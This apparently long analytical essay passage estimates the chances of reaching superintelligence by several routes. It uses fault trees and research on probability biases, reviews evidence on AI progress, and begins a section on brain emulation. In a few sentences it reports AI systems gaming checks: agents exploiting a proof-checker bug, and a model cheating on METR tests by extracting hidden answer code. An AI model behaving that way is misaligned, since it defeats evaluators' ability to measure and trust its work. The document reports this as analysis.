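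A small increase in the chance of success can be a large proportional reduction in the chance of failure. If AI has a 90% chance of leading to superintelligence, three independent backups raise the chance that at least one route succeeds by only 2.7 percentage points, to 92.7%, but they cut the chance that every route fails by more than a quarter, from 10% to 7.3%.

How much a route adds also depends on the order in which we count the routes, so no single figure measures its contribution in every context. If we started with the three lesser routes, which together have a 27.1% chance, adding AI would raise the probability by about 66 points. The total would still be 92.7%.

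### Why a deadline usually shrinks the gain

A forecast with a deadline needs the same formula with probabilities for that date: the chance that AI has not arrived by the deadline, multiplied by the chance that another route has, given that AI has not. A deadline raises the first probability because AI might succeed only after it, which leaves more room for another route to come first. It also lowers the second, because the other routes might take even longer than AI.

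Suppose AI has a 90% chance of succeeding eventually but only a 60% chance by 2050. The three other routes each have a 10% chance eventually but only a 1% chance by 2050, because they need long trials, slow brain scans or a new generation of scientists. Together they add 0.4 × (1 − 0.99³), or about 1.2 percentage points, to the probability that at least one route succeeds by 2050, compared with 2.7 points to the eventual probability. The gain by 2050 would be smaller if a delay in AI were evidence that the others would be delayed too.

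A deadline can increase the gain from the other routes. If each had a 3% chance of succeeding by 2050, together they would add about 3.5 percentage points, more than they add eventually. In this example, the chance that AI has not succeeded by the deadline is four times the chance that it never succeeds, so the gain shrinks only if the other routes' combined chance by the deadline is less than a quarter of their eventual chance. That seems likely for slow routes and early deadlines, such as genetic enhancement by 2040.

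If AI had not arrived by 2050, that would be weaker evidence than a permanent failure, because progress might only have been slow. But a slow economy or a shortage of chips could explain the delay, and either would also have held back emulation.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers face the same problem when they install backup equipment. Suppose a power station has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail once in 10,000 times. But a flood or a mistake by the technician who services them could disable both.

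The beta-factor model splits each pump's chance of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from causes that disable every pump at once, and the rest from causes that affect one pump alone. For n pumps with small failure probabilities,

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

If Q is 1% and β is 10% (again invented), the probability that two pumps both fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108. That is nearly eleven times the probability for independent pumps, even though nine-tenths of each pump's failures are independent of the other's. A third pump lowers the probability only to about 0.00100. The engineers would reduce the risk more by protecting the pumps from floods, or by buying a third pump of a different kind and putting it in another building.

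The approximation works for pumps because they rarely fail. Routes to superintelligence may fail often, so it is safer to calculate the shared and separate failures exactly, as in the example of the four routes. In that example, the shared condition accounted for 50 of each route's 70 percentage points of failure, a β of about 71%. Engineers can estimate β from records of failed equipment, but nobody has comparable records for routes to superintelligence, so any β for them would be a judgement.

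The simple model also assumes that a shared cause disables every route, whereas many obstacles would stop only some of them. More detailed versions allow for causes that disable only two or three units. Suppose AI and emulation share a condition that has a 50% chance of holding, and each succeeds 60% of the time if it holds. Each then has a 30% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 42%. A third route with the same odds that needed the same condition would raise this to 47%. A third route with a 30% chance but no connection to the others, which is roughly what genetic enhancement offers, would raise it to 59%.

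The unrelated route therefore adds more than three times as much to the probability of success as the related one. If only full superintelligence counts, the 30% for enhancement would have to be much lower, since Bostrom expects enhancement to reach only the weak form.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Engineers often combine such probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works down through its possible causes. Gates join the events. An event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, while an event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen.

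Barrett and Baum apply this method to a catastrophe caused by self-improving AI. At the top of their tree, six conditions must all hold. Self-improving AI must be able to become superintelligent, somebody must build a seed AI, and containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on them. Whether superintelligence arrives depends only on the first two conditions and the part of containment that would stop a seed AI from improving itself to superintelligence.

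Novel design, emulation and a catch-all category appear as alternative ways to create a seed AI. Novel design can also be achieved in different ways, including by building a "self-improvement specialist", which would be worse than people at most things but unusually good at AI research. Emulation requires three steps to all succeed: scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital model, and simulating the model.

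Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Invented numbers can still show how the gates work. If scanning has an 80% chance of success, translation has an 80% chance once the scan exists, and simulation has a 50% chance once the model exists, emulation has a 32% chance. If novel design has a 50% chance, the catch-all has a 5% chance, and all three routes are independent, the chance that somebody builds a seed AI is 1 − 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.95, or about 68%. If there is a 60% chance that a seed AI could become superintelligent, and nothing limits its growth, the total is about 41%. Adding more ways to build a seed AI could not raise the total above 60%.

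That calculation would be wrong if the same requirement appeared in two branches. Cheap computing, for example, would help both to simulate a brain and to develop a novel AI. The correct method is to calculate the tree's probability once with cheap computing and once without it, then average the two results, weighted by the chance of each case. Barrett and Baum's diagram also has arrows from research review boards to every type of seed AI project, so strict boards could make all the alternatives less likely, though not necessarily to the same degree.

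In the part of the tree about safe goals, the paper marks two gates "AND/OR?" because it is unclear whether one safety measure would be enough or several would have to work. It suggests giving a probability to each possibility. The same method would work for a dispute about whether AI needs both massive computing power and mathematical insight, or only one of them. If each has a 50% chance of being achieved and they are independent, the chance of AI is 75% if either is enough and 25% if both are necessary. Someone who finds the two views equally plausible should average these figures to get 50%.

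### Guesses about "at least one"

Few people calculate such totals, and psychologists have found that people are bad at estimating them intuitively. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and one on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of a series to be too close to that of its individual events, so they overestimated the chance that all of the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

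Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three bets of this kind:

- Draw one red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red. The chance of winning is 50%.
- Draw a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, from a bag in which 90% are red. The chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%.
- Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

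Most people preferred the run of seven to the single draw, and the single draw to "at least once". In both comparisons they chose the bet they were less likely to win, though the differences in probability are small. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the number they are given, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little.

Tversky and Kahneman point out that people are too optimistic about plans because plans usually require a series of steps to succeed. Emulation and iterated embryo selection are both such plans. People also underestimate the risk that a complex system will break down, because it fails if any essential part does. Someone could therefore overestimate each route's chance of success, because it needs many steps, and then underestimate the chance that at least one route will succeed. The two errors might roughly cancel out, but there is no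 reason to expect them to.

The marble draws were independent, so the correct answer was clear. Routes may not be independent, so a low guess for "at least one" may not be a mistake. A person who started from 30% and adjusted only to 50% for four routes would be far too low if the routes were independent, but almost exactly right if they shared the condition in the earlier example.

The marbles were also not much like one-off technological developments. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) compared repeated events with unique ones, with and without causal links between them. Its results suggest that people use different strategies to judge whether several events will all happen, so the size of the bias in one kind of problem may be a poor guide to its size in another.

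A more basic error is to rank a narrow possibility above a wider one that includes it. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*, studied this error by giving people brief case descriptions and asking them to rank seven categories. Some categories contained others, as South America contains Brazil, so ranking Brazil as more probable than South America was always wrong. It is the same error to think that superintelligent AI is more likely than superintelligence arising at all, because the total probability must be at least as high as the probability of each route.

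### When lists make an outcome seem more likely

Listing the possibilities also changes how likely they seem. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave college students and experienced mechanics trees of possible reasons a car might fail to start, each with four to eight branches. One tree for mechanics had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and all other problems. The mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of these branches.

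The second group should have moved all the cases for the three missing branches into "all other problems". For example, if people shown the full tree put 40 cases under those branches and 8 under "all other", people shown the short tree should put 48 under "all other". Both students and mechanics moved too few, so they underestimated the causes left out of the tree and gave too large a share to those still shown.

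Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure what belongs in the catch-all branch, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, though they still adjusted too little. Readers of Bostrom's list who are asked about unknown routes may also give them too little weight, and so may Bostrom.

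Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they split it into two branches. Adding detail to the tree in other ways had only small effects. An author who lists neuromorphic, mathematical and brute-force AI separately might therefore make AI seem likelier than an author who lists it once, even if both have the same evidence.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general theory around this effect. They propose that people judge the evidence for descriptions of events rather than for the events themselves. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for A, and s(B) the strength for its alternative B, then

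judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the ways an event could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to bring more evidence for it to mind. "Heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" can seem a likelier way to die than "a natural cause", although the two mean the same thing. Suppose a reader has 3 units of evidence that superintelligence will arrive and 3 that it will not, and so judges the chance to be 50%. If a list of routes raises the evidence for arrival to 5 units, the judged chance rises to 62.5%, even if the reader has learned nothing new about the routes.

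Listing ways superintelligence could fail to arrive lowers the judged chance that it will. If the reader then read about wars, bans, economic failures and technical barriers, and this raised the evidence against arrival to 5, the judged chance would fall back to 50%. Books about ways to succeed and ways to fail could therefore move the same reader's estimate in opposite directions, even if every statement in them were true.

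Experts are affected too. In one experiment, thirty-two men with experience of planning searches judged a fictional case of a lost person. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first considered possibilities inside it. Across all the scenarios, most of the men gave probabilities that were too high to be consistent with one another.

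*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) cites similar results for trial verdicts, financial audit outcomes, product failures and patient survival. Several of these are forecasts, but they concern events that experts have seen many times, and none of the experiments involved a technology that nobody had built.

### When lists make an outcome seem less likely

Unpacking does not always raise the judged probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues) found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect on its judged probability, while listing atypical ones lowered it. In related work, students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from "a natural cause", even though both descriptions cover the same deaths. The students seem to have judged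 the whole category partly by asthma and flu, which are weak examples of it.

This conflicts with support theory's prediction that naming the parts will generally raise the estimate. It also suggests that the choice and order of routes could matter. A list that began with brain implants and wiser committees might make superintelligence seem less likely than the word "superintelligence" alone would, especially to a reader who finds both routes far-fetched.

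Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that extra detail could make an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They argue that people find long descriptions harder to process and take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. A detailed list of routes to superintelligence might therefore make an AI expert who already knows them all less confident that one will succeed, but make a newcomer more confident.

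Ignorance can also make the parts seem too unlikely. *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, describes conditions in which people's estimates for a complete set of alternatives add up to less than 100%. In one example, some people judge how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judge the reverse. One must be true unless the two freeze at the same temperature, but the average answers add up to less than 100%. People seem to give both claims low probabilities when they know almost nothing in favour of either. The same could happen with estimates for the routes to superintelligence, which are at least as unfamiliar as these freezing points.

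Karmarkar and Kupor found the opposite of support theory's prediction when they gave a probability for each cause. In one experiment, they told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read about a single kind of flea, another about seven kinds without separate probabilities, and a third about seven kinds with small probabilities, such as 8%, that added up to 58%. Participants then rated how likely infection was on a scale from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely".

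Across Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments, people who saw the small probability of each cause judged the outcome less likely than people who saw only the total. In some cases, telling people about another unlikely cause lowered their estimate even though the cause made the outcome more likely. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that each small number makes people think about why the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these thoughts in a way closer to averaging than to adding.

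Other psychologists later reanalysed the data and found that most people had stayed near the stated total, while a minority of very low answers had produced much of the effect. When the researchers repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers, only 61% of those who saw the seven probabilities mentioned the 58% total, compared with 84% of those who saw only the total. People who mentioned the total showed no effect. Others had made mistakes such as averaging the seven figures.

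In the flea case, a pie chart greatly weakened the effect, and giving people a similar addition problem beforehand removed it. But neither removed the effect in every case. In another case, 21 small probabilities added up to 96%, and even with a chart, people who saw them gave much lower estimates than people who saw a single figure. Simple misunderstanding therefore explains a good part of the effect, though perhaps not all of it.

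Each infection came from only one kind of flea, so the flea probabilities could simply be added. Doing the same for four routes that each have a 30% chance of success would give an impossible 120%, because more than one route can succeed.

### Which bias to expect

Whether people overestimate or underestimate the combined probability depends largely on what they are shown. Vivid descriptions of plausible routes without probabilities, like those in Bostrom's chapter, may raise a reader's estimate, and splitting AI into several entries may raise it further. A list of mostly unfamiliar or far-fetched routes may lower the estimate. A table that gives each route a probability of a few per cent may also lower it, because some readers will average the figures or stay too close to one of them.

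Dependence between routes makes the errors harder to correct. A reader who raised their estimate from 30% to 76% after seeing four routes might have calculated correctly for independent routes, or might have overreacted to the list. Either way, 76% would be too high if the routes shared an important condition.

A forecaster can get a more reliable estimate by listing the main reasons AI might fail, rather than five chances of success, and giving each reason a probability. For each reason, the forecaster then estimates the chance that some other route would still succeed. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of failing for lack of an insight into intelligence and a 10% chance of failing because society can no longer support advanced research. If another route would succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second, the other routes add 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.051, or 5.1 percentage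 points.

Almost all of that comes from the missing insight. Adding routes that a social collapse would also stop would not change the 1%, but a better brain scanner could raise the 25%. The method is still subject to the bias that Fischhoff and his colleagues found, because the forecaster may forget some of the ways AI could fail. It therefore needs an entry for reasons nobody has thought of, and the experiments suggest making that entry larger than feels natural.

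## Artificial intelligence

This route requires researchers to find a program that thinks, which need not be a copy of anyone's brain. In 2014 Bostrom considered three ways to find one: repeating evolution in a computer, borrowing principles from the brain, and working out intelligence from first principles. The programs that have since come closest are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, which draw on all three approaches.

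### The older approaches

An evolutionary search copies simple programs with small random changes, keeps the copies that perform best, and repeats. Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to replay the evolution of nervous systems in full. He multiplied a rough count of the world's neurons by the calculations per second needed to simulate one neuron and by about a billion years. To finish within a year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second (FLOPS). The fastest supercomputer of 2013 was about 300 trillion times too slow even for the low end of that range.

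Bostrom thought this revealed little about how hard AI is. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, so engineers who did could greatly reduce the computing power needed, but he could not say whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. Cutting five from the high estimate would leave 10³⁹ FLOPS, which is hopelessly out of reach. Cutting twenty-five from the low estimate would leave 10⁶, which a home computer of the late 1990s could exceed, so the range is too wide to give a date or rule anything out.

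Brain-inspired design looked more practical. In The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that researchers already knew that the brain is a neural network, learns through reinforcement, and handles perception in a hierarchy. He thought they might need only a few more principles. But he preferred the mathematical approach because it would force programmers to understand what they were building. He compared the mathematical approach to working out the answers in an exam and brain-inspired design to copying them from a classmate.

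The leading approach requires less understanding than he hoped for. Developers start with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They have it predict what comes next in a passage of text, then adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After repeating this over trillions of words, they train the network further by rewarding it for completing tasks. Genewein and colleagues say that these later stages have begun to use at least as much computing power as the original training. The finished model's parameters stay fixed, but it can often give better answers if it uses more computation for each answer.

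The artificial neurons and rewards used in AI come from the study of brains and behaviour. AI's reliance on massive computation resembles evolutionary search, although training calculates how to adjust the network instead of trying random changes. Evolutionary methods have also returned. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program and the system keeps the best versions. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices. The mathematical theory behind AIXI has been used after the fact to explain training. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a network to predict well approximates an ideal method from that theory, though they call such arguments incomplete.

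This mixing makes Bostrom's three approaches poor backups for one another. If large trained networks failed to lead to superintelligence, that would also be evidence against much of the brain-inspired and search-based work that went into them.

### Four pathways beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues start from human-level AI, or "AGI", which they define as a system that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks. Their definition of superintelligence is much more demanding than Bostrom's. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine could therefore meet Bostrom's definition, by greatly outperforming the best individual minds, before it met theirs.

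Scaling means using more computing power, larger models and more data. Performance on many tests has followed approximate power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by a similar proportion. Scaling is the only one of the four pathways with a historical record to extrapolate from. But lower error has no simple relationship to new abilities, and more computation alone achieves little in most domains. Even chess programs depend on clever ways to ignore most possible moves.

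If scaling stops working, researchers might find a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from extensions of present methods, such as giving models longer memories or letting them keep learning after training. A new paradigm would replace the network's basic design or the way it learns, perhaps by using hardware that works more like neurons. Genewein and colleagues think such a change and its effects are nearly impossible to predict.

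A third possibility is that large groups of AI systems get far beyond human level even though no single system does. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI systems developers could run might grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand copies would become more than 15 million in three years. The copies could share what they learned almost instantly, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so an organisation would need fewer layers of management. However, human groups gain from diversity as well as numbers, and it is unclear how much a million copies of one model would gain from working together.

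In recursive improvement, AI helps develop better AI, which then helps even more. It could do this by writing better code and designing better chips. It could also produce proofs, tools and solutions for later systems to learn from, as DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from its own games. The researchers add division of labour, in which specialised systems waste fewer resources and so leave more for further specialists. They compare these mechanisms to genetic, cultural and cooperative evolution in humans, and point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for food.

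### Which obstacles the pathways share

Genewein and colleagues name seven possible bottlenecks and, in an appendix, assign most of them to particular pathways. The table below follows the appendix where possible. An asterisk marks a judgement based on the rest of their discussion.

| Bottleneck | Scaling | New paradigm | Collectives | Recursive improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little money, energy or hardware | Yes | Yes, when testing ideas at scale | Yes | Yes |
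| Too little good data | Yes | Less, if it learns from fewer examples* | Less, if existing models are good enough* | Yes, if training on AI output makes models worse |
| Neural networks reach their limits | Yes | No* | Partly* | Partly* |
| Research gets harder | Indirectly* | Yes | Little* | Yes, through diminishing returns |
| AI cannot form new basic concepts | Yes | Less, if it learns from raw experience* | Partly* | Yes, it would slow to the pace of experiments* |
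| No good test of superhuman ability | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes |
| Deliberate slowdown | Depends on the rules* | Depends on the rules* | Depends on the rules* | Depends on the rules* |

A shortage of resources is the only bottleneck that the appendix lists under all four pathways, but it would stop scaling first, because scaling means using more resources. A more efficient algorithm could let the other pathways continue on existing hardware, and Genewein and colleagues think cost might then be only a minor problem.

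The pathways differ more in how the limits of neural networks would affect them. If those limits kept AI below human level, there would be no human-level systems to multiply or to automate research, so only a new paradigm could still lead to superintelligence. If AI reached human level before meeting those limits, collectives could still work. The four pathways can therefore substitute for one another better above human level than below it.

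The lack of good tests is a less obvious common cause. Developers improve a system by measuring it and keeping what works, which is hard when no human can judge the answers. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Some agents reported the cheating and eventually organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. A self-improving system with a faulty test could keep getting better at passing the test without improving at anything else.

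### How far AI has come

The best-known measure of progress, METR's task length, has the same weakness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the "50% time horizon". It measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI works.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, rose from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information, states that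 the leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 4,800 times as long as 30 seconds, or about twelve doublings.

The latest figures are much less certain than the trend. METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

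Lee also points out that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree about whether they did it well. Faisal reports that no model reached METR's standard on work that depends heavily on judgement. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter task lengths than METR's chart. He says the length of real tasks at OpenAI, measured at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating the chart would predict.

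Both sets of measurements could be right, because a system might improve quickly at tasks with clear answers and slowly at the rest. The chart would then be a poor guide to superintelligence, which has to cover many general domains, even though it would be a good guide to programming and mathematics.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The recursive improvement pathway implies that progress should accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can partly check this. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for such acceleration, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff, and published the results on 5 November 2026.

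METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

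The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of the research. Staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. In informal polls, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. If the polls were even roughly right, the gap between 12 and 1.9 would suggest that something other than staff productivity, such as waiting for experiments, now limits the pace.

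Even the 1.9 is open to doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as one sudden jump with no change in the underlying rate. Only the unreleased models rule that out, and few outsiders can examine them. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said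 it is hard to tell by how much.

An earlier METR experiment found much less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up cost about $2,500 in human labour, and allowed each model up to $10,000 per run. It then calculated the budget below which AI would achieve a larger improvement than human researchers, and above which it would achieve a smaller one.

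The answer ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought many of the ideas were usable but not very original. The test did not include the newest models, and it covered a single, heavily optimised task for which the easy improvements had already been found. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's account that AI helps researchers a great deal but does not yet replace them.

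### Chips, power and data

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, mostly because of higher spending. If spending stopped growing and only chips kept improving, a thousandfold increase would take about 17 years instead of five.

Growth in spending will have to slow before long. A hypothetical annual budget of $100 billion that kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year would exceed the world economy's present annual output within eight years. The money also has to fund chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Developers are already planning data centres that need about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Extra chips help less if they sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips, a problem that gets worse as models grow.

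Even so, the work AI can do today would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. A halt in spending would therefore hurt collectives of existing systems less than it would hurt attempts to train much larger ones.

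Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality training text later this decade. Models trained on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. A more promising method is to have a model spend extra computation on problems, then train the next model on only the good answers. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, so it may widen the gap between AI performance on those tasks and on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

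METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months. METR's researchers had little confidence in this conclusion because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Experts disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares their estimates. It is a report for the research organisation RAND, largely drafted by language models and checked by people. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends give central estimates in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task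 was 2047.

Differences in definition explain part of the spread in forecasts. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. But Sarma and colleagues find that large disagreements remain even among people with the same definition, similar training and the same data.

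Almost all the estimates have moved earlier. The survey median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey the year before. Sarma and colleagues regard agreement between different methods as a stronger signal than any one of them, but the methods are not fully independent. Naam notes that several well-known forecasts rest on METR's task lengths, so an error in that chart would affect them all. The later survey also predates most of the evidence described above, and none of these dates is for superintelligence, which would come later if it came at all.

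### The case against language models

Some researchers expect language models to stop short of human level however large they become. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the basic approach needs additions. A trained model does not keep learning from experience as a person does. It may state falsehoods with confidence or obey instructions hidden in a document. Models also learn from records of people's actions, which often leave out what those people knew at the time. A model that imitates these records can draw wrong conclusions about the effects of its own actions.

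Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, makes the more radical argument that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because something that experiences the world has to connect symbols to physical reality. He and his colleagues think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on what people knew before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test of whether an AI given what Einstein knew in the early 1900s would find the theory. He said the AI systems of 2025 would clearly fail.

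The thought experiment sets a standard that no individual could have met. No person living before Newton could have reached general relativity either, and the missing concepts took many generations to develop. A large group of AI systems that ran experiments and built on one another's results might also develop such concepts. OpenAI says that its AI has recently constructed a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That is strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat their training data, but it does not settle the matter, because Lerchner can reply that the proof uses concepts people had already invented.

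Genewein and colleagues say that most of the practical weaknesses have become less serious with each generation of models, as developers added new kinds of training and tools. They do not know whether this will continue. If it does, critics of the basic recipe could be right about the original language models, but systems developed from them could still reach human level.

### How much room AI leaves for the other routes

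The other routes matter only if AI fails or arrives late, so AI's progress has made them less likely to matter. It has also changed why AI would probably fail. A decade ago, AI might easily have failed because nobody could find the right kind of program. That could still happen, but a larger share of the remaining risk now comes from a severe economic decline, a catastrophe or a ban, and some of these would stop other routes too.

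In the earlier example with invented figures, the other routes added 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 5.1 percentage points, where 0.2 was the chance that AI would fail for lack of an insight. If progress in AI cuts that chance to 0.05 and leaves everything else unchanged, they add 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1.4 points. This change halves AI's overall chance of failure but reduces the contribution of the other routes by almost three-quarters.

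A sceptic about language models can reasonably keep a figure nearer 20%, but the reason for the doubt affects which routes then matter. If the problem is that present models cannot learn continually, emulation avoids it, because a faithful copy of a brain would learn as the brain does. If Lerchner is right that computation alone cannot discover new concepts, an emulation might not be able to either, and enhanced humans would be the safer backup.

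The forecasts suggest how much time those backups have. A child born from an embryo selected today would still be at school for most of the 2030s, when human-level AI would arrive according to the markets and computing models, and would be about twenty in 2047.

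## Whole brain emulation

Technicians could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, but they would need very detailed knowledge of its parts. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists two requirements: a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. Neuroscientists now have a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, but they do not yet have all the rules even for a worm.

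### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation, which works inside as the brain does, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I its input and O its output. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The rule f turns the brain's present state and input into its next state, and the rule g turns a state into behaviour. A model simulates the brain if it produces nearly the same behaviour from the same starting state and inputs. It emulates the brain if its states also change according to f, though it may label them differently.

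Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make up an answer, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

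No model could match a brain exactly for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error grows until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that brains work despite being noisy. A model whose errors were smaller than that noise would behave as the original might have.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website accompanying a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets a minimum level of detail for a brain model. The model must include nearly all the neurons, several types of cell, and an accurate map of the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. It must also run on the timescale of nerve impulses, but each neuron can be a single point with no internal structure. A model could meet this minimum and still behave nothing like the animal. Nobody knows whether a faithful model would also need hormones,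 individual proteins or the non-neuronal cells called glia.

### Scanning

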